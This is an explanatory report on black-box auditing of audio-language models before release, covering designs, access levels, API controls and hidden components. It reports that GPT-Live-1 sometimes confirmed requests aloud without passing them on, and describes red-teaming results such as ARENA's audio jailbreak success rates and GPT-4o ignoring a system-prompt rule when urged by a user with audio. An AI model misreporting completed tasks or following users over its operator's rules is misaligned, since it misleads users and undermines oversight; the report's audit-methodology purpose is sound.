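# Black-box auditing of audio-language models before release: what an auditor can query and what stays hidden

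## What is being audited, and what does black-box access mean?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes in sound, often with text, and answers in text, speech or both. Developers use such models to build voice assistants, accessibility tools and audio-analysis software. Before a developer releases a model, an auditor may test this target model for unsafe, unfair or privacy-breaching behaviour. The auditor may work for the developer or come from outside. Often the auditor has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, its internal signals or the filters the developer has put around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call such access typical of most current third-party evaluations. The conclusions an auditor can draw from the outputs depend partly on how the system processes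 sound.

### One question, two designs

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of safety, fairness and privacy tests for speech models. It opens with the example of a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The question is harmless, and an adult might ask it in the same words.

A cascade, the older design, runs separate programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the waveform into a transcript, a text-only language model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and speech synthesis may then read the answer aloud. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that early voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri worked this way, as did ChatGPT's early voice mode. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on a newer speech system, points out that only text passes from one program to the next. The language model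 therefore gets the same text whether a child or an adult says the words.

The language model also receives the speech recogniser's mistakes and has no sound to check them against. In a multiple-choice quiz example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), the recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante". Without the clue to Canada, the system answered New York City instead of Toronto. Jung and Choi (2026) found in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* that a single wrong character in Korean can change which question the user seems to have asked.

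In an end-to-end model, a neural network called an audio encoder converts the waveform into numerical representations and passes them straight to the language model, without a separate transcription step. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of these representations. Continuous embeddings are vectors that keep much of the detail of a voice. Discrete tokens are units from a fixed inventory, which the language model handles much as it handles pieces of words, but they lose some fine acoustic detail. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a hybrid, "semi-cascaded" system in which an audio-language model takes in the speech and a separate synthesiser speaks the reply.

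The language model inside a cascade never receives sound. From outside, though, the whole system looks the same as an end-to-end one because both take in sound and return an answer. Aloufi and colleagues count both as audio language models.

A developer with a question-answering product still has reason to choose either a cascade or an end-to-end model. *AzeroS* (2026) compares systems from one model family on VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants that depends mostly on getting the words right. The cascade scored 76.05, close to the 77.52 of a text-only model, while the paper's own end-to-end model scored 72.91. On AIR-Bench, where emotion, tone and speaking style count, the order reversed and the cascades did poorly. *ChipChat* (2025), which describes a fast cascaded assistant, cites several studies in which cascades of strong components were more accurate than end-to-end models.

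### What the transcript leaves out

Paralinguistic cues are what a voice conveys beyond its words, including age, accent, emotion, identity, and the pauses and emphasis that make a sentence sincere or sarcastic. A transcript omits nearly all of these cues, and usually other sounds too, such as laughter, music, traffic, or a second person in the room.

An adult who asks about the light bulb can reasonably expect instructions, but a child should get a warning or advice to fetch an adult. Wang and colleagues wrote a set of such requests, checked that each was harmless as text, and played them to several models in a synthetic child's voice. They counted how often each model simply answered and how often it acknowledged the child with a warning or a refusal.

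GPT-4o-Audio answered every time. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, answered in 98.2% of cases, Gemini-3-Pro in 59.5% and Gemini-3-Flash in 49.8%. The researchers also gave text models the same requests with the cue written out ("The speaker is a child"), and the highest rate of warning or refusing among these models was 92.5%. So language models in general could apply the rule about children when the speaker's age was stated, but a child's voice often failed to trigger it. The voices were synthetic and the cues deliberately obvious, so Wang and colleagues suspect that performance on real recordings may be worse.

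The right answer can depend on where the speaker is as well as who is speaking. A question about a pregnancy or a layoff is ordinary in private, but it needs a more careful answer when other voices are audible in the background.

In other cases, the voice should change nothing. He et al. at Princeton asked GPT-4o whether to promote a construction worker based on one spoken sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker". They used 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female. The model recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. For a makeup salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%. The samples are small (65% of 20 is 13 voices, 34.8% of 23 is 8), and some variations of the test showed less bias or none, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. The finding that identical words got different verdicts is more solid. In a cascade, the voice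 could not have caused this difference, provided the recogniser transcribed everyone correctly.

An auditor of an audio-language model must check that the model's answers change with the voice or the setting when they should, and stay the same otherwise.

### Receiving sound is not the same as using it

It would be convenient if the design settled the matter, with cascades deaf to tone and end-to-end models sensitive to it. Billa gives good reasons to doubt this. He defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

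$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $A$ is the audio, $T$ its transcript, $Y$ the correct label, and $I$ the mutual information, that is, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For most factual questions the surplus is close to zero, because the words are enough. For sarcasm it isn't. In the light-bulb case, if $Y$ is "plain instructions" or "warning", the transcript is nearly useless and almost everything depends on the voice.

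Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is near zero, an end-to-end model and a cascade built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. He paired three open speech models with cascades of this kind. Ultravox came very close to matching its cascade. When they sorted news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. When both got a story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade.

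None of the end-to-end models clearly beat the strongest cascade at recognizing emotion, where they ought to have the advantage. On lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the cascade named the emotion correctly 51.8% of the time from the words alone. The three open end-to-end models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. These are small or older models, and training aimed at tone of voice might well change the result, but an auditor cannot assume that a model which receives audio will act on it.

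The remedy is to vary the sound while keeping the words the same. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) call such tests counterfactual audits. Each item keeps the transcript fixed and changes the emotion, the prosody (rhythm and intonation) or when the emotion shifts. A child and an adult asking the same question about a light bulb form a counterfactual pair.

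### Audits, benchmarks and red teaming

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. An audit therefore needs a standard to judge the model against, whether that is a law, a published policy or a claim by the developer.

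A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. *VoxSafeBench*, for example, has 22 tasks in English and Chinese. In red teaming, a tester searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, usually changing tactics after each answer. In the light bulb example, running a benchmark would mean giving every model the same few hundred child-voiced requests and reporting a percentage. A red team would try different ages, phrasings and background noises until the warning disappeared. An auditor might do both, and would then have to say whether the developer's claim that its assistant adapts its advice to children is true.

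A benchmark percentage measures performance only on the items somebody chose to include. One red-team success proves that a fault exists, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into it. A red-team success rate depends on how hard the team searched.

Some writers define "audit" more strictly. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures properties of a system, "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. They define a "frontier AI audit" as a third-party assessment of a leading developer that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that standard, a tester with only a query interface performs an evaluation and not a frontier AI audit. Casper and colleagues use a wider definition that includes black-box work, but they argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous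 audits.

### What "before deployment" adds

Once a model is public, anyone can probe it, and complaints and incidents build up into a record that an unreleased model lacks. The auditor can reach an unreleased model only through the developer, who decides when access begins and perhaps which version the auditor tests. Brundage and colleagues note that when assessments involve non-public information, developers can substantially influence their timing, their scope and whether they are published.

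Time is short because testing has to finish before the launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and an outside tester on the same schedule has no more time than they do. The findings can also go out of date quickly. If the developer replaces the audio encoder or adjusts a filter a week after the test, the result for the child's voice may no longer hold.

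Early testing gives developers a chance to repair a fault before any child encounters it. In pre-deployment tests, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

### What a threat model states

To interpret a test result, readers need to know what the tester could do. A threat model states in advance what the tester controls, what the tester observes and what is out of reach. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automated red teaming of audio-language models. In its threat model, the auditor can create text and audio, query the target model and read its responses, but cannot access the model's weights, gradients (which show how small changes to an input or a weight would alter the output) or internal safety mechanisms. The auditor may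 use other models to generate material, moderate it and label results. He, Huang and colleagues assume this level of access because they think it matches internal safety auditing before deployment.

Small differences in these terms can change what a test measures. A tester who can upload any sound file may alter individual samples of the waveform, but one who has to talk into a telephone cannot. Aloufi and colleagues observe that the way a model represents audio also determines whether an adversary can work at the level of tokens or of the waveform. Two testers with different access may therefore report failure rates for the same model that cannot be compared, even if both worked carefully.

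### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for access come from computer security and software testing. Casper and colleagues use three of them and add a fourth of their own.

Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. In the running example, the auditor submits the light-bulb question in a child's voice and an adult's voice, then compares the answers.

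Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. It might include input embeddings, the activity of some neurons, or sampling probabilities, which are the chances the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose both voices get the same plain instructions. An auditor who can read the probabilities may still find that the child's voice raised the chance of a reply beginning with a warning from 2% to 30% (invented figures). The two written answers would not show this difference. Grey-box access varies with how much of the inner workings developers reveal. Casper and colleagues call the form closest to white-box access "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

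White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further. Billa, for example, recorded the internal states of two open models at nine layers while they processed 1,000 utterances, and tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the voice's pitch and energy from those states. The formula recovered both fairly well, right up to the last layer he examined. He then erased the directions that carried pitch and energy and ran the models again. Ultravox's accuracy at naming emotions fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%, whereas erasing the directions that carried text reduced it to zero. The model apparently held information about the voice but made little use of it. Billa urges caution about the emotion scores, since erasing random directions also lowered them, and his methods would miss anything the model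 encodes in a non-linear way. He could not repeat the analysis on Gemini, which outsiders can reach only through a query interface. A black-box auditor who gets identical light-bulb answers for both voices likewise cannot look inside to see whether the model lost the child's age or kept it without using it.

Outside-the-box access covers the system's history and setting: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. For the light bulb, an auditor might ask how many hours of children's speech the training data contained, or whether the developer's staff had already tested young voices and what they found. An auditor may have this access alongside any of the other three kinds of access, or alone, by reading the files without querying the model.

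Brundage and colleagues include training data in their definition of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. If a report lists only "white-box access", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw the model's training recordings.

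## What can the auditor send, and what comes back?

ARENA's threat model leaves the auditor with only the text and audio sent to the target and the responses that come back. He and colleagues write one exchange as

$$r = \mathcal{M}_t(q_p, a),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the target, $q_p$ the text, $a$ the audio and $r$ the response. The auditor chooses $q_p$ and $a$, reads $r$, and has to infer everything else.

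He and colleagues had internal audits in mind, but an internal team could have much more access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, divide auditors into internal ones, who belong to the organisation under audit, external ones, whom the organisation hires, and third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. An internal auditor works for the company that holds the weights, and no technical barrier stops the company from handing over gradients or filter settings as well. He and colleagues chose to limit themselves to black-box access for three of their four targets, which were open models that they ran on their own machines and whose internals they could have inspected. They reached only the fourth, GPT-Audio, through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model.

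Cen and Alur point out that a black-box test needs no access to proprietary code or data, costs less than a deeper inspection and still works after the developer changes how it trains the model. Another advantage is that any fault it finds is one that someone outside the company could trigger.

External auditors usually have to work with black-box access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant more usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. ARENA's threat model therefore describes an external auditor at least as well as the developer's own staff. Cen and Alur's definition of black-box access includes queries of the auditor's own choice, so an auditor who can only run a list of questions approved by the developer has less than black-box access.

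### What goes in

Commercial systems take more inputs than ARENA's formula shows. A fuller version would be

$$r \sim \mathcal{M}(s, h, q, a, F; \tau),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $h$ the earlier turns of the conversation, $q$ the text, $a$ the audio, $F$ the tools the model may call and $\tau$ the sampling settings. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its response partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers.

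The auditor can send the same request as text, audio, or both. They can type the light-bulb question, play it in a child's voice, or type "Can you help with this?" and attach the child's recording. They can also vary which text is paired with which recording. ARENA counts a fault only when the text looks harmless by itself, so whatever makes the request dangerous has to come from the audio.

The same description of a sound can also produce different waveforms. He and colleagues had a sound generator produce several versions from one description and tried them until one drew an unsafe answer. Allowing 16 versions instead of one raised the attack success rate from 70% to 95% on Audio Flamingo 3, from 59% to 96% on Qwen2-Audio, and from 49% to 85% on MiMo-Audio. They conclude that the exact waveform is a major factor. But 16 versions also give the attack 16 chances, and they report no comparison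 in which they played one clip 16 times, so some of the gain may come from asking more often. An auditor who tests only one recording per case will probably miss faults for both reasons.

The system prompt holds standing instructions that a product's developer writes and its users normally do not see. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference says that one of the company's speech interfaces also accepts system messages at any later point in the conversation. An auditor who writes the system prompt tests the model under the auditor's instructions, which may differ from the finished product's. For example, the product's prompt might tell the model to send children to an adult, which could completely change the result.

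With Realtime, an auditor can also delete earlier messages and insert invented ones anywhere in the history, except spoken replies attributed to the assistant. To test how the model treats a child after five minutes of friendly spoken conversation, the auditor therefore has to hold that conversation for each test, and it will vary slightly each time.

The sampling setting that matters most is temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from its most likely next word. A study by He and colleagues replayed fixed attacks at different temperatures and found that success on Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 86% at 0.3 to the low-to-mid 70s between 0.7 and 1.2. On MiMo-Audio, it fell to 10% at 1.5. At high temperatures, the models often paraphrased the sound scene without following the harmful request, or drifted into refusing. Top-p, which cuts off the least likely words, had a weaker and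 less regular effect. Because a tester can change the failure rate substantially without changing the test items, a rate reported without the temperature is hard to interpret.

Tools are functions that the model can ask an application to run. The auditor can define a dummy function for switching off the power to a ceiling light and see whether the model calls it when a child asks. In Realtime, the application returns the function's result as free text, so the auditor can also supply a false or alarming result and see how the model responds.

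These controls all fit within black-box access because none of them shows the auditor anything inside the model. But a customer who talks to a finished app usually controls only the words, the voice and the surroundings, and so may be unable to trigger a fault that appears only with a special system prompt and a temperature of 0.3. A business building its own product on the API could still trigger it.

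### What comes back

An auditor with black-box access can collect text, speech, refusals, tool calls and timing. The auditor needs to listen to speech as well as read the transcript, because a transcript doesn't show whether a warning was sincere or mocking. Refusals arrive as ordinary text or speech, and a refusal from the model can look just like one from a filter around it. A request that fails because of a dropped connection or an exceeded rate limit produces no answer, but a careless script might count the failure as a safe answer.

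A voice model's tool calls can contradict its speech. GPT-Live-1 is an OpenAI voice model that hands tasks to a second model, the backend. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports developers' complaints that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without passing it on. An auditor who kept only the speech would wrongly record the task as completed.

The transcript of a user's words may contain "light bulb" even if the target heard something else. OpenAI explains that its Realtime models take in sound directly while a separate speech recogniser writes the transcript, and it advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide". Asking the target what it hears, as He and colleagues do before each test question, gives more direct evidence and needs no extra access. In a cascade, however, the language model reads the transcript itself, so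 an auditor who can read it is seeing an internal signal and, to that extent, has grey-box access.

Token probabilities are grey-box access too. Realtime can return log probabilities, but those in its transcription events are for the recogniser's transcript, such as the probability the recogniser assigned to the word "bulb". To measure how close the target came to giving a warning, an auditor needs the token probabilities for the target's reply.

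### Three commercial speech interfaces

OpenAI has a second speech interface besides Realtime. It opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). The model is full duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks. OpenAI gives the technical details on its model page, *GPT-Live 1*, and in its developer guide, *Migrate to GPT-Live*. Google publishes the specifications of its competing Live API, and Google Cloud described the transcripts of user and model speech in documentation from June 2025.

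The table is based on the companies' documentation as it stood between August and November 2026, except for the entry on Google's transcripts of the user's speech, which comes from the older documentation.

| | OpenAI Realtime | OpenAI GPT-Live-1 | Google Live API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Text, audio, images | Text, audio | Text, audio, images, video |
| Returns | Text, or speech with a transcript | Speech and text | Speech and a text transcription |
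| Transcript of the user | Optional, from a separate recogniser | Optional, in timed fragments | Optional (June 2025) |
| Tools | Function calls | Function calls, which the backend selects | Function calls, Google Search, Google Maps |
| Usage limits | Depend on the customer's usage tier | 25 to 500 simultaneous sessions, depending on tier | 15 minutes per audio-only session; other limits depend on the platform |

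Some of these differences determine which tests an auditor can run. Google's *Capabilities of the Live API* states that its native audio models always require audio input and always answer in audio. An auditor therefore cannot send such a model the light-bulb question as text alone, with the speaker's age written out, and compare the response with its answer to the same question in a child's voice.

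GPT-Live raises a different problem because OpenAI lets the developer choose the backend independently of the voice model. The backend does the reasoning and selects the tools, but OpenAI's migration guide warns that the service does not automatically send it the audio. A voice model might therefore detect that a child is speaking and pass on only the words, leaving the backend with the same limited information as the language model in a cascade. The guide advises developers to identify any decision that depends on the original sound and to route the audio separately. An audit result therefore applies only to the combination of voice model and backend that the auditor tested.

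### How the channel changes the test

A researcher can feed a sound file directly to an open model, but a commercial service may convert, filter or compress the sound first. Digital audio can hold frequencies only up to half its sample rate. OpenAI's Realtime interface takes uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples a second by default, so it can carry frequencies up to 12 kHz. Google's interface takes 16,000 samples a second, which limits it to 8 kHz, and it resamples audio sent at any other rate, according to the *Live API capabilities guide*. A traditional telephone line uses 8,000 samples a second, and its 4 kHz limit cuts off much of the hiss of an "s" and some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another. A model that recognises a child from a studio recording may therefore not recognise the same child over the phone.

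Noise reduction can remove the sounds an auditor is using as a test. OpenAI offers it as a setting in Realtime, and Microsoft builds noise reduction and echo cancellation into its Voice Live interface. When OpenAI's filter is on, it processes the audio before the model receives it. An auditor might test whether the assistant speaks more discreetly about a pregnancy when other people are talking in the room. If the filter removes the other voices, the model receives audio in which the user seems to be alone. If the assistant then speaks indiscreetly, the product has failed, but retraining the model would not fix it.

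Live conversation also requires a way to determine whose turn it is to speak. With a file, the model answers after the recording ends. In a Realtime session, either the application or automatic speech detection marks the end of the user's turn. GPT-Live listens continuously and controls when it speaks. A child might ask how to change a light bulb, pause, and then add that it is sparking. A model that answers during the pause gives ordinary instructions to someone in danger, and a test that uses only complete recordings would not reveal this failure.

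Interruptions also mean that the user may hear less than the model generated. OpenAI notes that its server can finish generating while the user's player still has a second of audio left to play. If the user cuts in, the log may contain an unsafe sentence that nobody heard. To handle this, Microsoft's realtime interface has a command that lets the application truncate the assistant's message at a chosen millisecond. With GPT-Live, stopping the speech doesn't stop the backend's work, so a purchase could go through after the caller has said "stop". Auditors need to decide beforehand whether to score the generated reply, the part the user heard or the action.

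An auditor can run a large fixed test set within the usage limits. In an invented example, 1,000 requests, each made in two voices and repeated ten times, would take 10,000 minutes at half a minute per conversation. At GPT-Live-1's lowest limit of 25 simultaneous sessions, the test would take just under seven hours, and at five cents a minute it would cost $500 before backend charges. A search that revises each test after seeing the answer is slower, because the attempts have to run one after another. Google also limits long conversations, ending a connection after about ten minutes and an audio-only session after fifteen, unless the developer resumes the session or compresses its history. Compression may drop something the child said at the start, so the model would give later answers without information the auditor assumes it still has.

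The model may change during the audit or soon after it. OpenAI provides "snapshots", which lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. It lists a snapshot of *gpt-realtime* dated 28 August 2025, but only an undated name for each of *gpt-realtime-2*, *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* and GPT-Live-1. An auditor cannot tell from an undated name alone whether the model has changed since an earlier test.

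Even a version number may not identify the system an auditor is querying, because one product name can cover several systems. GPT-Live-1.1 became the voice of ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to developers on 19 November. Diario TI, citing an analysis by the site i-SCOOP, reports that the API version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories while the ChatGPT version got significantly worse in four. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* names the four as sensitive content, mental health, emotional dependence and violence. It also reports that OpenAI ran some of its other tests, on whether the models admit their mistakes, without the safeguards of the released versions. Both articles are second-hand accounts of OpenAI's results.

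### What to obtain in writing

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse when those no longer hold. To write such conditions, an auditor with black-box access needs many facts that only the developer can supply. The following minimum combines the points above and is not a published standard.

1. The exact version of the target and of any backend, with a promise to freeze both or report every change. Otherwise the auditor may combine answers from two different systems into one failure rate.

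2. The system prompt and the state of the safeguards, including any difference from the planned release. The developer may keep the filters' workings secret, but the auditor has to know whether they were on, because a test without them measures a system that customers will not get.

3. A list of the inputs the auditor may control, from audio files and live speech to earlier turns and tools. Readers can then see which routes nobody tested and will not mistake them for safe ones.

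4. The path of the audio, with its sample rate, compression, resampling and noise reduction. Without this, the auditor cannot say whether a cue such as a child's voice had any chance of reaching the model.

5. The temperature and other sampling settings of the planned release, and permission to repeat each query. The settings can shift the failure rate considerably, and a single answer says little about a system that answers partly at random.

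6. The right to keep complete outputs, including original speech, tool calls, error codes and times, with a note of which model wrote each transcript. Another person can then check the scoring, and nobody has to guess whether silence was a refusal or a lost connection.

7. The number of queries, simultaneous sessions and days available, and the maximum length of a conversation. These set how hard the auditor can search, and the public documentation may not give them. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum, according to Diario TI, that the GPT-Live-1.1 page omits the limits for each usage tier.

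8. Permission to send harmful requests and to use other models for writing tests and judging answers. A provider's automatic abuse controls could otherwise suspend the auditor's account halfway through. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, and until an auditor has one, the contract has to do that work.

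## What stays hidden, and how does that blur the results?

A child's voice asks an assistant how to change a ceiling light bulb, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." An auditor who wants the assistant to be careful with children would probably count this as a pass. The model may have declined because it noticed the child's age, but it may also have misheard the question, or a filter may have written the reply.

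### What the auditor cannot see

Each hidden component would answer a different question about that reply.

| Hidden component | What it would tell the auditor about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | How small a change to the recording would turn the refusal into instructions, and whether a little further training would remove it |
| Audio embeddings | Whether the signs of a young voice survived the audio encoder |
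| Activations | Whether later layers still distinguish the child from an adult, and whether the refusal depends on that distinction |
| Internal transcript | Which words the model worked from |
| System prompt | Whether the developer told the model to turn away children or questions about electricity |
| Input and output filters | Whether the question reached the model, and whether the model wrote the reply |
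| Training data | Whether the model learned from enough children's speech to recognise a child |
| Unshown reasoning | Whether the model mentioned the speaker's age before it answered |

An end-to-end model produces no separate transcript, but Billa found something close to one inside two open models. He used the logit lens, a technique that converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into words as if that layer were the last, and words from the recording appeared. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports the same effect, at varying strength, in several speech models, but none in a model with random weights.

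A transcript helps to sort errors by cause. When Ultravox and its matching cascade both put a news story under the wrong topic, the transcript was correct in 81% of cases, so the error came from the language model's reasoning. When both misjudged whether a sentence was positive or negative, the transcript was faulty in 66% of cases. A black-box auditor would see only the wrong answers in both tasks, and could not tell the developer whether to work on the model's speech recognition or its reasoning.

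Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer may hide this text from users. Asking the model afterwards why it refused is a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

### One refusal, four explanations

The model may have misheard the child's question as something it could not answer, perhaps because the room was noisy. It may have understood and refused, either because the speaker was a child or because it refuses all questions about electrical work. An input filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. Or the model may have written full instructions for climbing a ladder and changing the bulb, and an output filter may have replaced them with an apology, in which case the child's safety depends on that filter working.

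Follow-up queries can narrow this down. The auditor can ask the target what it hears (a recognition check), type the same words, play them in an adult's voice, or repeat the original recording. The table gives the results expected from each cause, though real systems will not always match it.

| Cause | Recognition check | Same words as text | Adult voice | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misheard | Wrong or missing words | An answer | An answer, if the adult's speech is clearer | Refusals may come and go |
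| The model understood and declined | Correct words | A refusal if the words were the reason, an answer if the voice was | The same as for text | Mostly refusals, in varying words |
| An input filter blocked the request | Perhaps the same refusal, because the filter receives the same recording | A refusal if the filter judges words | A refusal unless the filter judges voices | The same refusal each time, if the filter works by fixed rules |
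| An output filter replaced the answer | Correct words | Probably a refusal, because the instructions would be similar | Probably a refusal, unless the filter considers who is speaking | Mostly refusals, with an occasional answer that slips through |

Suppose, in an invented example, that the target repeats the child's question correctly. It gives instructions when the auditor types the question or plays it in an adult's voice, but refuses the child in nine of ten repetitions, in slightly different words each time. Mishearing now looks unlikely, and so does a filter that blocks the words themselves. Something in the system is responding to the child's voice, and it could be the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt, or a filter that estimates age from the sound. The auditor's four follow-ups would give the same results in each case.

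The wording and timing of a refusal are weak evidence of whether it came from the model or a filter. An identical apology every time suggests a filter with a stock message, but developers can also train a model to use a stock sentence, and a filter can have another model write a new message each time. A very fast refusal suggests the request never reached the model, although short replies are also quick to generate. Speech that begins and then breaks off suggests an output filter, but a bad connection can have the same effect.

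The recognition check is a separate query with a different instruction, so a correct answer does not prove that the target heard correctly when it refused. The check that He and colleagues built into ARENA has the same limitation. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the target may have heard correctly but not followed the instruction. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three speech models to transcribe recordings in six English accents. Two had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, depending on the accent. The third, LFM2-Audio, had an overall error rate of 50.1%, partly because it sometimes answered the speaker's question instead of transcribing it.

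In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer a question about the speaker, with two possible answers, from sound alone. SALMONN-13B scored 60% when the researchers left out replies that matched neither option, but 45.3%, below chance, when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They concluded that their test could not separate a model that does not perceive a cue from one that perceives it but does not answer in the requested form.

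Changing the voice has a similar weakness, because a child's recording may differ from an adult's in clarity and loudness as well as in the speaker's age. The auditor should run the recognition check on both recordings. Even then, more queries cannot distinguish two causes that always produce the same output. A log entry showing whether a filter had acted would distinguish them, but only the developer has the log.

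### Scoring safety only after comprehension

Mishearing can inflate a safety score. If a target misunderstands a dangerous request and talks about something else, the answer is harmless, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the target would have helped had it understood. Aloufi and colleagues tried to remove this problem by checking comprehension before scoring safety. They tested two models with published weights, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal.

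The researchers gave the models 1,400 unsafe requests, each as both text and speech, with 100 in each of 14 categories such as self-harm, drug abuse and privacy violations. One synthetic voice, a neutral American woman's, read all of them, so differences between categories could not come from the speaker. A judge model first decided whether each answer showed that the tested model had understood the request. It scored safety only for answers that did, labelling each one a refusal, a harmless answer, a risky answer with warnings or a harmful answer. The researchers counted risky answers as unsafe despite the warnings.

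| Result | Phi-4 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (speech, understood) | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless answer (speech, understood) | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answer (speech, understood) | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Inconsistency between text and audio | about 22% | about 31% |

These averages hide large differences between categories. Phi-4 refused 84.9% of the requests that would violate someone's privacy but only 10.1% of those on controversial topics. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 21.4% of the requests about drug abuse and 4.6% of those on controversial topics.

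The researchers call their inconsistency measure "cross-modal safety inconsistency" and describe it as the relative fall in safety performance when the input changes from text to audio. They give no formula. The measure may describe a fall in refusals or a rise in unsafe answers. It cannot be the relative fall in the share of safe answers, because about 88% of Qwen2-Audio's scored answers to speech were safe, and a relative fall of 31% would mean that 128% of its answers to text had been safe. The measure shows that both models did worse on speech and that the gap was larger for Qwen2-Audio, but readers cannot work out from it how many extra unsafe answers speech produced.

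The comprehension check probably removed few answers. Phi-4's percentages for animal abuse are consistent with 97 of 100 requests remaining, and Qwen2-Audio's for child abuse with 89. The check was also less reliable for refusals. The judge inferred comprehension from the answer itself, and its instructions let a refusal count as understood if it related to the question. A bare apology contains almost no evidence of comprehension, so a model that misheard a request and apologised could pass the check and be counted as refusing safely. A separate recognition check would catch some of these cases.

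The safety labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 150 answers without seeing the judge's decisions. On the 50 answers from the safety tests, the two agreed about comprehension 96% of the time but about the safety level only 68%. With that much disagreement, the gap between 9.9% and 11.4% is too small to show which model is safer.

### What a model may hold about the speaker

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their Princeton study of GPT-4o, argues that an end-to-end model often receives more information about a speaker than its task requires. The paper recommends giving the model only the information it needs, which for a simple command assistant may mean using a cascade.

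To test whether GPT-4o could recognise voices, He and colleagues played it clips of 12 public figures from videos published after its training data ended. They removed clips whose speakers the model could identify from the words alone. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, but under the researchers' system prompts it refused only 1.5% to 16.1% of the time, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it named the right person in 11.5% to 100% of cases. An auditor who asked without those prompts and received refusals might have wrongly concluded that the model could not recognise voices.

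In another test, the system prompt told GPT-4o to refuse to infer emotions in a workplace, while the user's message urged it to ignore the rule. GPT-4o refused every time when it had only a transcript, but with audio it refused for only 43.1% of 174 clips. An auditor who could read the system prompt would therefore still have to test whether the model obeyed it. It remains unsettled whether the ability to identify people proves that a model stores voiceprints, according to He and colleagues.

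Work on open models shows that a model's answers can leave out information its internal signals contain. Qwen2-Audio uses the audio encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a simple classifier that read the encoder's internal signals identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when Qwen2-Audio was asked directly.

Banerjee and colleagues found a much wider gap when the text contradicted the voice. A classifier could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the signals that reached Qwen2-Audio's language model, but when the text made a false claim about the speaker, the model's answers usually followed the text. When the researchers blocked the model from using the claim directly as it wrote a free-form answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. Nobody could have known from the original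 answers that the evidence from the voice was available inside the model.

Asking a model directly about a speaker can also miss an attribute that affects its answers. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked their three models to name a speaker's accent, they were right in 35 of 180 attempts (19.4%), barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. But 18 human raters, who did not know which accent had prompted which answer, found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to American ones. This evidence is only moderately strong because each accent had one male and one female source voice, so the effect may come from those voices, and because an automated judge that compared all six accents at once found no significant difference.

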